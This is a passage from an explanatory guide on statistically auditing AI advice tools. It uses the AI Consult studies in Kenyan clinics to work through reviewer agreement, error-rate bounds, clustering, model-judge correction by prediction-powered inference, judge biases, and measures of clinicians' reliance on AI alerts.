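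Splitting the reviews equally between the two groups helps reviewers find errors to learn from, but it makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. The 95% margin of error here is about 1.9 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the low-risk group, where four observed errors are scaled up to an estimated 380. A simple random sample of 400 would have had a margin of about 1.6 points. With 350 low-risk and 50 high-risk reviews, the margin would be about 1.5 points, but reviewers would find only seven or eight high-risk errors instead of 30.

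Sorting records by the AI's own alerts can help reviewers find some kinds of error but not others. In the AI Consult study, physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. (For clinicians without the tool, these are the colours it would have shown.) Red visits are therefore a good place to look for treatment errors, but an audit that skipped green visits would have missed many. For investigations, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so sorting by colour would not have helped.

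### Blinding the reviewers

The physicians who scored the Penda visits did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, or that the study was about an AI tool. Korom and colleagues told them only that the visits took place in primary and urgent care in Kenya, and which resources the clinics had. Reviewers who admired or distrusted AI therefore could not deliberately favour one group. Penda's 2024 audit lacked this protection, because its own quality team knew it was scoring answers from a tool that Penda wanted to use.

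Reviewers have to see the AI's advice to score it, but the institution can hide the model's version, the expert's name, and whether the expert followed the advice. It should also hide the outcome until the reviewer has given a first verdict, because a reviewer who knows that the patient died may well judge the same advice more harshly.

### Scoring some records twice

Two physicians independently scored 1,387 of the 5,666 visits, about a quarter. Agreement was modest, even though Korom and colleagues had trained the reviewers by video call and held regular sessions for questions.

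| Category | Scores within one point | Kappa for whether there was an error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 77.8% | 0.260 |
| Investigations | 66.0% | 0.285 |
| Diagnosis | 69.1% | 0.232 |
| Treatment | 67.1% | 0.223 |

The agreement rates in the middle column look better than they are. Two people who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. A 2 and a 3 also count as agreement, although only one of those scores means an error.

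*Kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Physicians found a treatment error in roughly half the visits, so two of them would agree about half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.223 therefore means they agreed in about 61% of visits. In the other 39%, one physician saw a meaningful treatment error and another did not.

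Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If two reviewers each find errors in 2% of records and agree on 97% of all records, kappa is only about 0.23. It is therefore best to report kappa with the percentage agreement and the error rate.

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect. For each case, a model ranked ten Hyperscribe notes using one clinician's form, then ranked them again using another's. The typical correlation between the two rankings was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions of the tool and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. Shah and colleagues think the correlation fell because the notes improved, not because the clinicians became less consistent. Many of the later notes scored close to full marks, which left little to separate them.

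Reviewers' mistakes can bias an error rate as well as blur it. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers miss a fifth of its errors and wrongly fault a tenth of its good advice. They will report an error rate of 13.5%:

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.135

Reviewing more records will not correct for reviewers' mistakes. When errors are rare, most of the records that reviewers fault may be sound, so the institution should recheck each alleged serious error. It should also recheck some of the records that passed, because otherwise it will correct the false alarms but not the missed errors.

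### What the physicians found

The main results come from visits between 1 March and 18 April 2025, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Category | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
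| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

A 16% relative reduction in diagnostic errors means about 5.5 fewer errors per 100 visits, or one fewer for every 18 visits. Treatment errors fell by one for every 14 visits. These are substantial improvements, but half the visits with AI Consult still had a treatment error by the reviewers' standard. That standard was fairly strict, since prescribing a drug that might cause minor unnecessary harm was enough for a score of 2.

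Poor agreement between reviewers probably didn't create these differences. If reviewers misjudge both groups equally often, their mistakes tend to make a real difference look smaller. This argument is weaker if something about the notes, such as their length, led reviewers to judge the two groups differently.

Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. They get these figures by multiplying the reductions in error rates by all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits. But only about 60% of visits during the study were eligible for it. Most of the others were types of visit that the study excluded, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines, dental visits and routine checks on healthy babies. The random sample came only from eligible visits, so it can't show whether AI Consult would reduce errors in the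 rest. If the benefit is limited to eligible visits, the estimates fall to roughly 13,000 and 17,000.

### What reviewers of notes cannot see

The physicians judged what clinicians wrote, which may differ from what they did. A clinician who listened to a child's chest but forgot to note it would look the same as one who never listened. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters in the group using it, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the 32% reduction in history errors may reflect better notes rather than better examinations. The diagnosis and treatment results are less prone to this problem, though a missing detail can make a sensible prescription look unjustified.

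Spoken advice is especially easy to miss. Reviewers marked advice to the patient or a follow-up plan as missing in 55% of visits with the tool and 63% of visits without it. Some of those patients had probably received advice that nobody wrote down.

Notes can also be wrong. One example in the reviewers' guide gives a child's age as eight at the top and as two further down. The reviewer could lower the score but could not ask the clinician which age was right. Reviewers also cannot see how ill a patient looked or what the patient could afford. Even a diagnosis that fits the notes perfectly may be wrong.

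Checking the verdicts against what patients did next can also mislead. Patients were less likely to seek care outside Penda if reviewers thought they had been given inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need.

For a small part of the sample, the institution can collect more evidence by asking the expert what happened, calling the patient, or listening to a recording if the patient agreed to one. If the extra evidence changes one verdict in 20, the notes are probably good enough for routine reviews. If it changes one in three, the institution should improve its notes before relying on the error rate.

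The same limits apply outside medicine. A reviewer of a law firm's files sees the final contract but may not know that the client insisted on a risky clause after the lawyer warned against it. A reviewer in a welfare office cannot hear what an applicant explained at the counter.

### When reviewers find no errors

Of the 99 clean cases in Penda's 2024 audit, the quality team gave 64 answers a score of 5, 21 a score of 4 and 14 a score of 3. These cases limit how common unsafe answers could have been, but don't rule them out.

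If a share *p* of all answers is unsafe, the chance of drawing *n* safe ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%. The solution is close to 3/*n*, so statisticians call it the *rule of three*:

upper limit = 3 / 99 ≈ 3%

An unsafe rate of 3% would have affected about 1,700 of the 56,050 visits in which clinicians used that version in 2024. If the team had found one unsafe answer, the limit would have been about 4.8%.

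The rule accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled. It assumes that the reviewers recognise every unsafe answer, which they may not. In their later review of the same version, Agweyu and colleagues found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. If that rate and that standard had applied to Penda's audit, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about one in 3,000, so the two reviews must have differed in something other than luck. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed longer answers, which gave the tool more chances to make mistakes. Penda's own staff may also have been more lenient, or more familiar with what is normal in their clinics.

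To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers would need to check 3,000 answers and find no unsafe ones.

### Reviews from the same expert

One doctor's records tend to resemble each other, because the doctor sees similar patients and has consistent habits. Ten records from one doctor therefore provide less information than ten from ten different doctors. The usual formulas for an interval don't account for this, because they assume that each review is independent.

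Statisticians measure this resemblance with a *within-cluster correlation*, which is 0 if records from the same expert are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. Suppose reviewers check 500 records, ten from each of 50 experts, and the correlation is 0.05:

design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

effective sample size = 500 / 1.45 ≈ 345

The 500 reviews give about as much information as 345 independent ones. If the error rate is 10%, the margin of error grows from 2.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Taking 50 records from each of only ten experts would reduce the effective sample to about 145, so reviewing a few records from each of many experts gives a more precise estimate. The institution won't know the correlation in advance, but it can estimate it from the first round of reviews.

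Korom and colleagues repeated their analysis with a model that allowed for clustering by clinician and for differences between clinics and patients. The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors barely changed, at 17% and 12%. The reduction in history errors fell from 32% to 25%. The reduction in investigation errors stayed at about 10%, but the interval now included no effect.

Scores also cluster by reviewer. If every planned review was completed, the 108 physicians gave an average of about 65 of the 7,053 scores in each category, and a strict physician would have marked down every visit they reviewed. The institution should assign records to reviewers at random so that one expert's records do not all go to the strictest reviewer. It can also use the records scored twice to identify unusually strict or lenient reviewers.

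### The cost of expert time

The clinicians who wrote the Hyperscribe forms reported a median of 18 minutes per case (range 5 to 30). Twenty of them spent 919 hours on the work over five months, including training. This comes to 17.7 minutes per accepted form, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. Shah and colleagues explain that the time covers reading the case, comparing several notes, writing the form and checking that it worked. Filling in a finished form should be quicker, so 18 minutes is a cautious estimate for budgeting.

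| Task | Reviews | Hours at 18 minutes | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 500 records once | 500 | 150 | $15,000 |
| Score a quarter of them again | 125 | 37.5 | $3,750 |
| Check 3,000 records for a serious error | 3,000 | 900 | $90,000 |

Most hospitals and large law firms can afford the first two tasks. The third would take almost as long as the entire Hyperscribe effort, and it would only set a limit on the error rate at one moment. Halving a margin of error takes about four times as many reviews, so an institution should decide how precise a figure it needs before it hires reviewers. If it would change the tool only when the error rate exceeded 10%, it gains little from knowing whether the rate is 2% or 3%.

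Dolin and colleagues, who write about predictive medical models, not language models, regard the shortage of expert verdicts as a central obstacle to monitoring. The remedies they mention include reviewing in batches and choosing the most informative cases for experts to label. Batches let the institution stop early if the first 100 records are clearly bad, but it needs to set a stopping rule before it starts. Applying an ordinary 5% test after each of five batches will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. Choosing informative cases is safe only if every record keeps a known chance of selection, so that the institution can weight the results.

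The institution can also save money by having a model score the remaining records, but it still needs expert verdicts to check the model's scores.

### When qualified reviewers disagree

When reviewers disagree, the institution should find out why. One reviewer may have overlooked a test result, which a short conversation will settle. If several pairs of reviewers interpret the same question differently, the form is unclear, and the institution should rewrite it and score the affected records again. Sometimes both reviewers have understood everything and still disagree, because people in their profession do. For example, one lawyer may think an argument is too weak to put before a judge, while another would lead with it.

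For the last kind, it helps to ask whether a competent professional could reasonably have given the advice, rather than whether the reviewer would have given it. Advice that the reviewer dislikes but can defend then doesn't count as an error. Some of the Hyperscribe clinicians had a similar problem when asked to pick the best and worst of several almost equally good notes, and one described this as looking for "a distinction without a difference".

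The first two reviewers should record their scores before they discuss a case, or the junior one may defer to the senior one. A third reviewer can settle any cases they still disagree on, preferably without knowing who gave which verdict. If the standard depends on local conditions, at least one reviewer should know those conditions. In the AI Consult study, 29 of the 108 physicians were from Kenya.

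When two physicians scored a visit, Korom and colleagues counted each score as half rather than settling disagreements in this way. This is fair and takes little extra work, but the single figure it produces doesn't show how much is in dispute. Suppose two reviewers score the same 400 records. Both find an error in 20, only one finds an error in 60, and neither finds one in 320. Averaging gives an error rate of 12.5%. The rate is 5% if only the undisputed errors count, and 20% if every suspected error counts.

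The institution should publish all three figures, because a larger sample would not narrow the gap between 5% and 20%. It should also keep the disputed records as a separate group. If experts often override the AI in those cases, they may not be rejecting good advice.

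## Using a model to score the remaining records

At 18 minutes per review, experts would need 6,000 hours to score 20,000 records. Instead, they can score a random 500 while a model judge scores all 20,000 for far less money. To give an idea of the difference, Shah and colleagues estimate that a model wrote scoring forms for Hyperscribe at about two cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician. But the judge also makes mistakes, and the institution needs the experts' scores to correct for them.

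### From a record to a flag

A program builds a prompt from the record and the experts' scoring form. The prompt contains the information the AI had, the advice it gave, the definition of an error and a few worked examples. The model answers each question on the form and gives a reason, and the program flags the record if the model answers "error". The prompt should leave out whatever the institution hides from its human reviewers, such as the outcome.

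The share of records that the judge flags differs from the error rate because the judge misses some errors and flags some sound advice. Suppose it catches 73% of errors and wrongly flags 3.8% of sound records. If the true error rate is 6%, it will flag 8% of records. If the true rate doubles to 12%, it will flag about 12%, so the flagged share will rise by only about half.

### Correcting the flag rate

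*Prediction-powered inference* combines the judge's scores for all records with the experts' scores for a random few. Write *Y* for the expert's verdict on a record and *J* for the judge's, each 1 for an error and 0 for no error. On any set of records, the average of *Y* equals the average of *J* plus the average of *Y* − *J*. The institution knows the first part for every record, and it can estimate the second from the subsample that experts scored:

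corrected rate = mean of *J* over all records + mean of (*Y* − *J*) on the subsample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size, even if the judge itself is badly biased. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the method needs a random subsample and good human verdicts because it uses them to learn how the judge errs.

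In an invented example, the judge flags 8% of 20,000 records. On the 500 that experts also scored, the verdicts were:

| | Experts find an error | Experts find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags the record** | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| **Judge does not flag it** | 8 | 452 | 460 |
| **Total** | 30 | 470 | 500 |

corrected rate = 8% + (30 − 40) / 500 = 8% − 2% = 6.0%

This is the same rate that the experts found on their own, because the judge happened to flag exactly 8% of the subsample as well. The benefit is in the margin of error. From the expert scores alone, the 95% margin is about 2.1 percentage points:

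1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500) = 2.1 points

With the correction, the experts' scores only have to measure the difference *Y* − *J*. It is +1 for the 8 errors the judge missed, −1 for the 18 false alarms and 0 for the other 474 records. These differences have a variance of 0.0516, which is hardly smaller than the 0.0564 for the experts' verdicts themselves. The judge's own flags have a variance of 0.0736, but it scored so many records that this adds almost nothing:

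1.96 × √(0.0516 / 500 + 0.0736 / 20,000) = 2.0 points

The plain correction counts every flag as a whole error, although experts found an error in only 55% of the flagged records. The tuned version gives the judge a weight, *w*:

tuned rate = *w* × mean of *J* over all records + mean of (*Y* − *w* × *J*) on the subsample

The best weight depends on how well the judge predicts the experts. When the judge scores far more records than the experts do, it is very close to the covariance of *Y* and *J* divided by the variance of *J*. For a yes-or-no judge, this is simply the error rate among flagged records minus the error rate among the rest:

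*w* = 22/40 − 8/460 = 0.55 − 0.017 = 0.53

The estimate is still 6.0%, but the variance left for the expert reviews to account for falls to 0.0355, and the margin of error falls to about 1.7 percentage points.

The weight also protects the institution from a poor judge. Suppose another judge catches the same 22 errors but flags 15% of the records. The plain correction has a margin of about 3.0 points, which is worse than using no judge. The tuned version lowers the weight to 0.27 and has a margin of about 1.9 points. If the flags were unrelated to the experts' verdicts, the weight would be close to zero and the result would depend on the experts alone.

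Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in *Science* in 2023 and published the tuned version, PPI++, in 2024. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites both papers.

The correction fails if the 500 records are not a random sample. Experts who checked only flagged records would never see the errors the judge missed. In the example, 8 of the 460 unflagged records contained an error, which suggests about 320 errors among all 18,400 unflagged records, or more than a quarter of all errors. The institution should also use a separate set of records to improve the judge's prompt. A prompt adjusted to fit the 500 will make the judge more accurate on them than on the other 19,500, so the correction will be too small.

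### How much expert work a judge saves

The judge in the example agrees with the experts on 474 of 500 records, or 95%, and its kappa is 0.60. Even with agreement this high, the institution would still need about 320 expert reviews with the tuned version, or about 470 with the plain one, to match the 2.1-point margin that 500 expert reviews give on their own. The tuned version therefore saves about 180 reviews, or 54 hours of expert time.

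The agreement rate is misleading because most records contain no error. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the experts on 94% of these records without saving any work.

The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' is more informative. When the judge scores far more records than the experts do, the share of expert reviews that the tuned version saves is roughly the square of this correlation.

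| Correlation between judge and experts | Share of reviews saved | Reviews needed to match 500 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 12% | 440 |
| 0.61 (the example) | 37% | 320 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 100 |

A mediocre judge therefore saves experts little work, and the institution can cut most of its reviews only if the judge is very good.

Disagreement between experts also limits how many reviews a judge can save. If two experts often reach different verdicts on the same record, no judge can reliably predict one expert's verdict. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the profession's average opinion could save only a share of reviews about equal to the kappa between two experts. For treatment errors at Penda, that kappa was 0.223, so the limit would be about 22%. Having several experts score each record in the subsample would raise the limit but take more expert time.

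Rare errors are even harder to measure. If serious errors occur in three of every 1,000 records, a random sample of 500 records will contain one or two on average, which is too few to estimate how often the judge misses them. Experts can still read the records the judge flags and act on any real mistakes, but this doesn't produce a reliable error rate.

### GPT-4.1 and the physicians at Penda

Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions they gave the physicians who reviewed visits for the AI Consult study. The models' reviews mostly showed larger benefits from the tool than the physicians' reviews did.

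| Category | Reduction in errors: physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Kappa: two physicians | Kappa: GPT-4.1 and a physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 47% | 46% | 0.260 | 0.283 |
| Investigations | 10% | 10% | 14% | 0.285 | 0.268 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% | 0.232 | 0.277 |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% | 0.223 | 0.346 |

The gap for diagnosis could easily be chance. The gap for treatment is harder to attribute to chance, because the 95% interval runs from 7% to 18% for the physicians and from 19% to 24% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's interval is narrow because the model could score every visit, which reduces sampling error but not bias in its scoring.

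One possible reason for the gap is that the judge, like the GPT-4o model behind AI Consult, comes from OpenAI. Clinicians with AI Consult changed their notes and prescriptions until its red alerts went away. The judge probably applies criteria similar to GPT-4o's, so it may give higher scores for changes that cleared the alerts as well as for better treatment. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Notes were also longer in the group with the tool, and the judge may score longer notes higher.

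GPT-4.1 may also have been closer to the truth, since a more consistent judge would make fewer of the random mistakes that hide part of a real difference. In every category except investigations, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more often than they agreed with each other. But this is only weak evidence that it was unbiased, because a judge can be consistent, agree with most physicians most of the time, and still be slightly too generous to one group.

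The size of the treatment gap also depends on the analysis. GPT-4.1's reduction falls to about 13%, almost the same as the physicians' 12%, in a model that groups visits by clinician and adjusts for clinic and patient. It stays at 20% in a second adjusted model that treats the grouping differently. The result may depend on how heavily the analysis weights clinicians who saw many patients.

GPT-4.1 clearly applied a different standard from the physicians in some cases. It found about 2% fewer investigation errors for each additional year of a patient's age, which roughly halves the rate over 30 years. The physicians' ratings showed no relation to age. GPT-4.1 also found diagnostic errors about 19% less often in insured patients than in patients paying cash, while the physicians found no difference. An institution that used GPT-4.1's raw flags to compare children with adults, or insured patients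 with others, could easily find a difference that its own experts would not.

Korom and colleagues suggest that model ratings could make such studies larger if physicians validate them on a subset of cases. This is reasonable, but good overall agreement is not enough validation. Researchers have to estimate the correction for the model's rating errors separately in each group, because the model may rate one group too favorably and not the other. Applied to AI Consult, this method would estimate the reduction in errors by the physicians' standard, so the result should be near the 13% found from their ratings. With a kappa of about 0.35 between the model and physicians, the confidence interval would be only slightly narrower than the one from physician ratings alone.

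### Agreement in other medical studies

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful overview and covers 49 studies. Agreement between model judges and humans was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for less structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies measured agreement in different ways, so these ranges are only a rough guide. For complex reasoning, model judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. A model is therefore likely to be better at judging whether a summary left out an allergy than whether a treatment plan was sensible.

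Many of these studies did little to check the judge. Thirteen of the 49 used no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only one study had put a judge into routine use.

A judge can have a high agreement rate and still miss many errors. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a GPT-5.4-mini judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 scored items. The judge in the worked example has almost the same agreement rate but misses more than a quarter of the errors. The 2026 study also tested its judge on only one model's answers.

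The figure also depends on which human verdict the judge has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%. Matching any one of several experts who disagree is easier than matching the majority, so a vendor that reports the first figure should also report the second.

*Beyond the Individual* (2026) compared physicians' scores with a model judge's scores for clinical intake notes written by three models. On one of its two sets of cases, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. If those held for an institution's own records, the judge would reduce the number of expert reviews needed by 44% to 74%. They may not hold, because grading a whole note differs from deciding whether advice was wrong.

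*AI Consilium* (2026) cites two less encouraging studies. In one, ratings of real cases by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. In the other, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. This seems right, because a judge that is reliable on drug doses may be unreliable on whether a referral was urgent.

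All of this evidence comes from medicine. A law firm or a welfare office can use the same correction, but it would have to check on its own subsample whether a model judge scores its cases accurately.

### Similar models and longer answers

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and had four models, each from a different provider, reply. A good reply would acknowledge that information was missing or ask for it. Four judge models, one from each of those providers, then scored all 200 replies.

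Judges tended to score the model from their own provider more leniently, even after the analysis adjusted for each judge's overall leniency. For GPT-5.5, the effect was about 10 percentage points. When each model was scored only by judges from other providers, a different model seemed least likely to give an overconfident answer. The study is small, with one model per provider, so it only roughly estimates the size of the effect.

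The judges were also lenient overall. On a sample of 50 replies, they accepted between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%, so the size of the gap depends a lot on which clinician's standard is right. Some of the test questions were also flawed, since 14 of the 33 shortened conversations behind this sample could still be answered.

An institution should therefore choose a judge from a different developer than the tool's if possible. This matters most when comparing two tools, because a judge from the same developer as one of them may give that tool higher scores than it deserves.

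Length can distort comparisons in the same way. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes a hypothetical case in which a student tests a setting that makes an AI's writing plainer. The setting also shortens the text, and the judge tends to score longer text higher, so its raw scores show no benefit. The student then scores 15 outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them, and the corrected result shows that the setting helps.

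Many AI tools make notes longer, so a judge's bias toward longer text is likely to come up in practice. One quick test is to add a few true but irrelevant sentences to 50 records and score them again. If the judge flags noticeably fewer of the longer versions, it has this bias.

### Errors that experts miss too

A judge and a tool trained on similar text may have the same gaps in their knowledge. If a dosing guideline changed last month, for example, the tool may recommend the old dose and the judge may approve it. Li and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of agreement cannot distinguish accurate scoring from these shared gaps.

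If the experts know about the new guideline, they will mark the old dose as wrong in the subsample, and the correction will raise the estimated error rate. If they don't know about it either, *Y* and *J* are both 0 and the correction does nothing. Prediction-powered inference estimates the error rate that the experts would have found if they had scored every record, so the estimate leaves out errors they would have missed.

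The institution can look for such gaps by planting known errors. A pharmacist might take 40 sound records and insert an error into the advice in each, such as a tenfold overdose or a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. Reviewers and the judge then score these records mixed in with ordinary ones. If the judge catches 36 and the reviewers catch 30, both are missing errors, and the published error rate is probably too low. The institution has to exclude the planted records when it calculates that rate. This method cannot reveal a mistake that nobody at the institution would think of planting, so later test results and appeal rulings remain a valuable separate check.

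### When the vendor updates the judge

None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether a judge's scores stay stable over time. This is a serious gap for monitoring, because a vendor can replace the model behind a judge as easily as the model behind a tool. An update to the judge could make the charted scores jump as much as Hyperscribe's did with newer models, even if the tool being monitored had not changed.

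The institution should use a fixed version of the judge and store that version, with the prompt, beside every score. When it has to change versions, it can run the new judge on the records that experts have already scored. Suppose the new version flags 11% of the 20,000 records and 55 of the 500 in the subsample. The experts' verdicts have not changed, so the new correction is:

11% + (30 − 55) / 500 = 11% − 5% = 6.0%

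The raw flag rate rose by three points and the estimated error rate did not change, without any new expert reviews. However, the old subsample can correct scores only for the period it came from. If the tool or its cases have changed since then, the judge may make different mistakes on the new records, so experts need to score a new random subsample in each reporting period.

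## What accepted and rejected advice shows

The share of advice that experts accept is easy to report because software can count it without expert review. A high acceptance rate does not establish that the advice is good or that experts use it well.

Suppose acceptance of a tool's advice rises from 85% to 95% in a year. The tool may have improved, or experts may have grown tired of checking its advice. The office may have started using it for easier cases, or a new version of the model may agree more readily with whatever the expert has already written. Any of these changes would produce the same rise in the log.

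### Telling right advice from wrong

Comparing the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice is more informative. The experts in the first example of 1,000 recommendations accepted 95% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, a gap of 35 percentage points. A wider gap means the experts are better at telling right advice from wrong.

An expert who accepts every recommendation has a gap of zero. An expert who rejects every tenth recommendation without reading it also has a gap of zero, even though their 90% acceptance rate might suggest careful checking.

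Calculating the gap requires reference judgements for a random sample of records, but no record of what professionals thought before seeing the advice. The gap therefore can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

### Adding the first judgement

If an institution has, in a random share of cases, recorded professionals' judgements before they saw the AI's advice, it can separate the cases in which the advice changed the decision from those in which it matched the first judgement. In a hypothetical welfare office, caseworkers decide whether to grant or refuse 1,000 sampled applications.

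| First judgement | AI's advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 760 | 755 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 84 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **877** | **123** |

The caseworkers' final decisions match the AI's advice in 901 cases, an acceptance rate of 90%. But in 800 cases they had already reached the same answer before seeing the advice. The office can learn how caseworkers weigh the advice against their own view mainly from the other 200 cases, where their initial answer differed from the AI's.

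Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such disagreements in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which experts switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which they keep their original answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

relative AI reliance = 84 / 140 = 60%

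relative self-reliance = 36 / 60 = 60%

The over-reliance rate overstates how often the advice caused a mistake. The caseworkers followed the AI's advice in 62 of the 100 cases where it was wrong, but in 38 of those 62 they had already made the same mistake on their own. After seeing the advice, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 24 cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 84.

In the table, the caseworkers' first judgements contain 180 errors, the AI's advice contains 100, and the final decisions contain 123. The office therefore made fewer errors with the tool than it would have made without it, but it would have made fewer still by following the tool every time. If caseworkers had always picked the right side when they and the tool disagreed, and kept the shared answer when they agreed, they would have made only 40 errors.

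When the expert and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be right, so reviewers can calculate both measures by scoring only the 200 disagreements. To estimate either error rate, they also need a random sample of the agreements, because the 40 cases in which both were wrong are among them. The relative self-reliance of 60% is based on only 60 cases, so it has a margin of error of about 12 points. Decisions with more than two options need extra rows.

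### The 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues' 2026 randomised trial of AI Consult included one of the most detailed reviews so far of how professionals respond to a language model's advice in routine work. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the advice in each of 1,000 red alerts, how far the clinician followed it, and whether that response was justified.

The paper presents the joint counts as a flow diagram. Only one way of matching its numbers to the categories fits the published totals:

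| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **Total** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |
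| **Response justified** | **180** | **86** | **18** | **284** |

The panel considered 918 alerts definitely or mostly safe and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The unsafe share is 4.2%, with a 95% interval of about 3.1% to 5.6%. This interval assumes that the alerts were a random sample, but the paper does not explain how the researchers chose them. Counting the neutral alerts as errors too would raise the share to 8.2%.

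"Safe and appropriate" is also a looser standard than "right". An alert recommending a harmless but unnecessary second temperature reading might well pass, so the 918 alerts don't show that AI Consult's red alerts are 92% accurate.

Clinicians distinguished safe from unsafe advice to some extent. They followed 78% of the safe alerts at least partly, compared with 60% of the unsafe ones. Because there were only 42 unsafe alerts, the 95% interval for this 18-point gap runs from roughly 3 to 33 points, and would be somewhat wider if clinicians' habits differ. The gap disappears if only full adherence counts, since clinicians fully followed 20% of the safe alerts and 21% of the unsafe ones.

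More than half of all responses were partial, so the reliance rates depend heavily on how an analyst classifies them. If partly following an alert counts as accepting it, over-reliance is 60% and under-reliance is 22%, but if it counts as rejecting the alert, the rates are 21% and 80%. The same 1,000 records could therefore be used to argue that clinicians trust alerts too much or too little. An institution should publish the partial responses separately and decide how to classify them before it sees the results.

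Splitting each alert into its separate suggestions would be even better. A clinician who accepts a new dose but declines an extra blood test has made two decisions, and a reviewer can score each one. A careful clinician may be right to follow only part of "mostly safe" advice.

The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, including 487 of the 573 partial ones and 214 of the 232 refusals. Since at most 18 refusals were justified, at least 188 of the 206 refusals of safe advice were unjustified. On this evidence, under-reliance on red alerts was a much more common problem than over-reliance.

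Clinicians fully followed 180 safe alerts and 15 that were neutral or unsafe, and the panel judged exactly 180 of these responses justified and 15 unjustified. The exact match is suspicious, because the panel may have judged each response only by whether the advice was good. If so, its verdicts add little to the ratings of the advice, and they may undervalue a clinician who refused advice for a good reason that was not recorded in the notes.

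An unjustified response also does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed. The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure between patients whose clinicians had the tool and those whose clinicians did not.

### The alerts that never appeared

The panel's sample contained no green or yellow responses, so it can show how often a red alert was bad, but not how often AI Consult failed to give one when it should have. When the tool misses a dangerous prescription, the clinician sees a green tick and doesn't have to do anything to accept it.

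Suppose a tool returns 10,000 responses, of which 1,000 are red alerts. If 4.2% of the red alerts are unsafe, reviewers who read only the red alerts will find 42 errors. If 2% of the other 9,000 responses miss a serious problem, the reviewers will not see those 180 errors, and will have found less than a fifth of the total.

This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the earlier quality study, physicians found treatment errors in about a third of visits where the last treatment check was green. Not all of those errors were serious, and the physicians were judging the notes rather than the green results.

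Other researchers may be able to look into this, because Agweyu and colleagues plan to deposit data from the trial within a year of its publication in June 2026. The data will include de-identified inputs, outputs and alert colours, and the scores from 2,000 visits that experts reviewed in depth.

### Visits left in red

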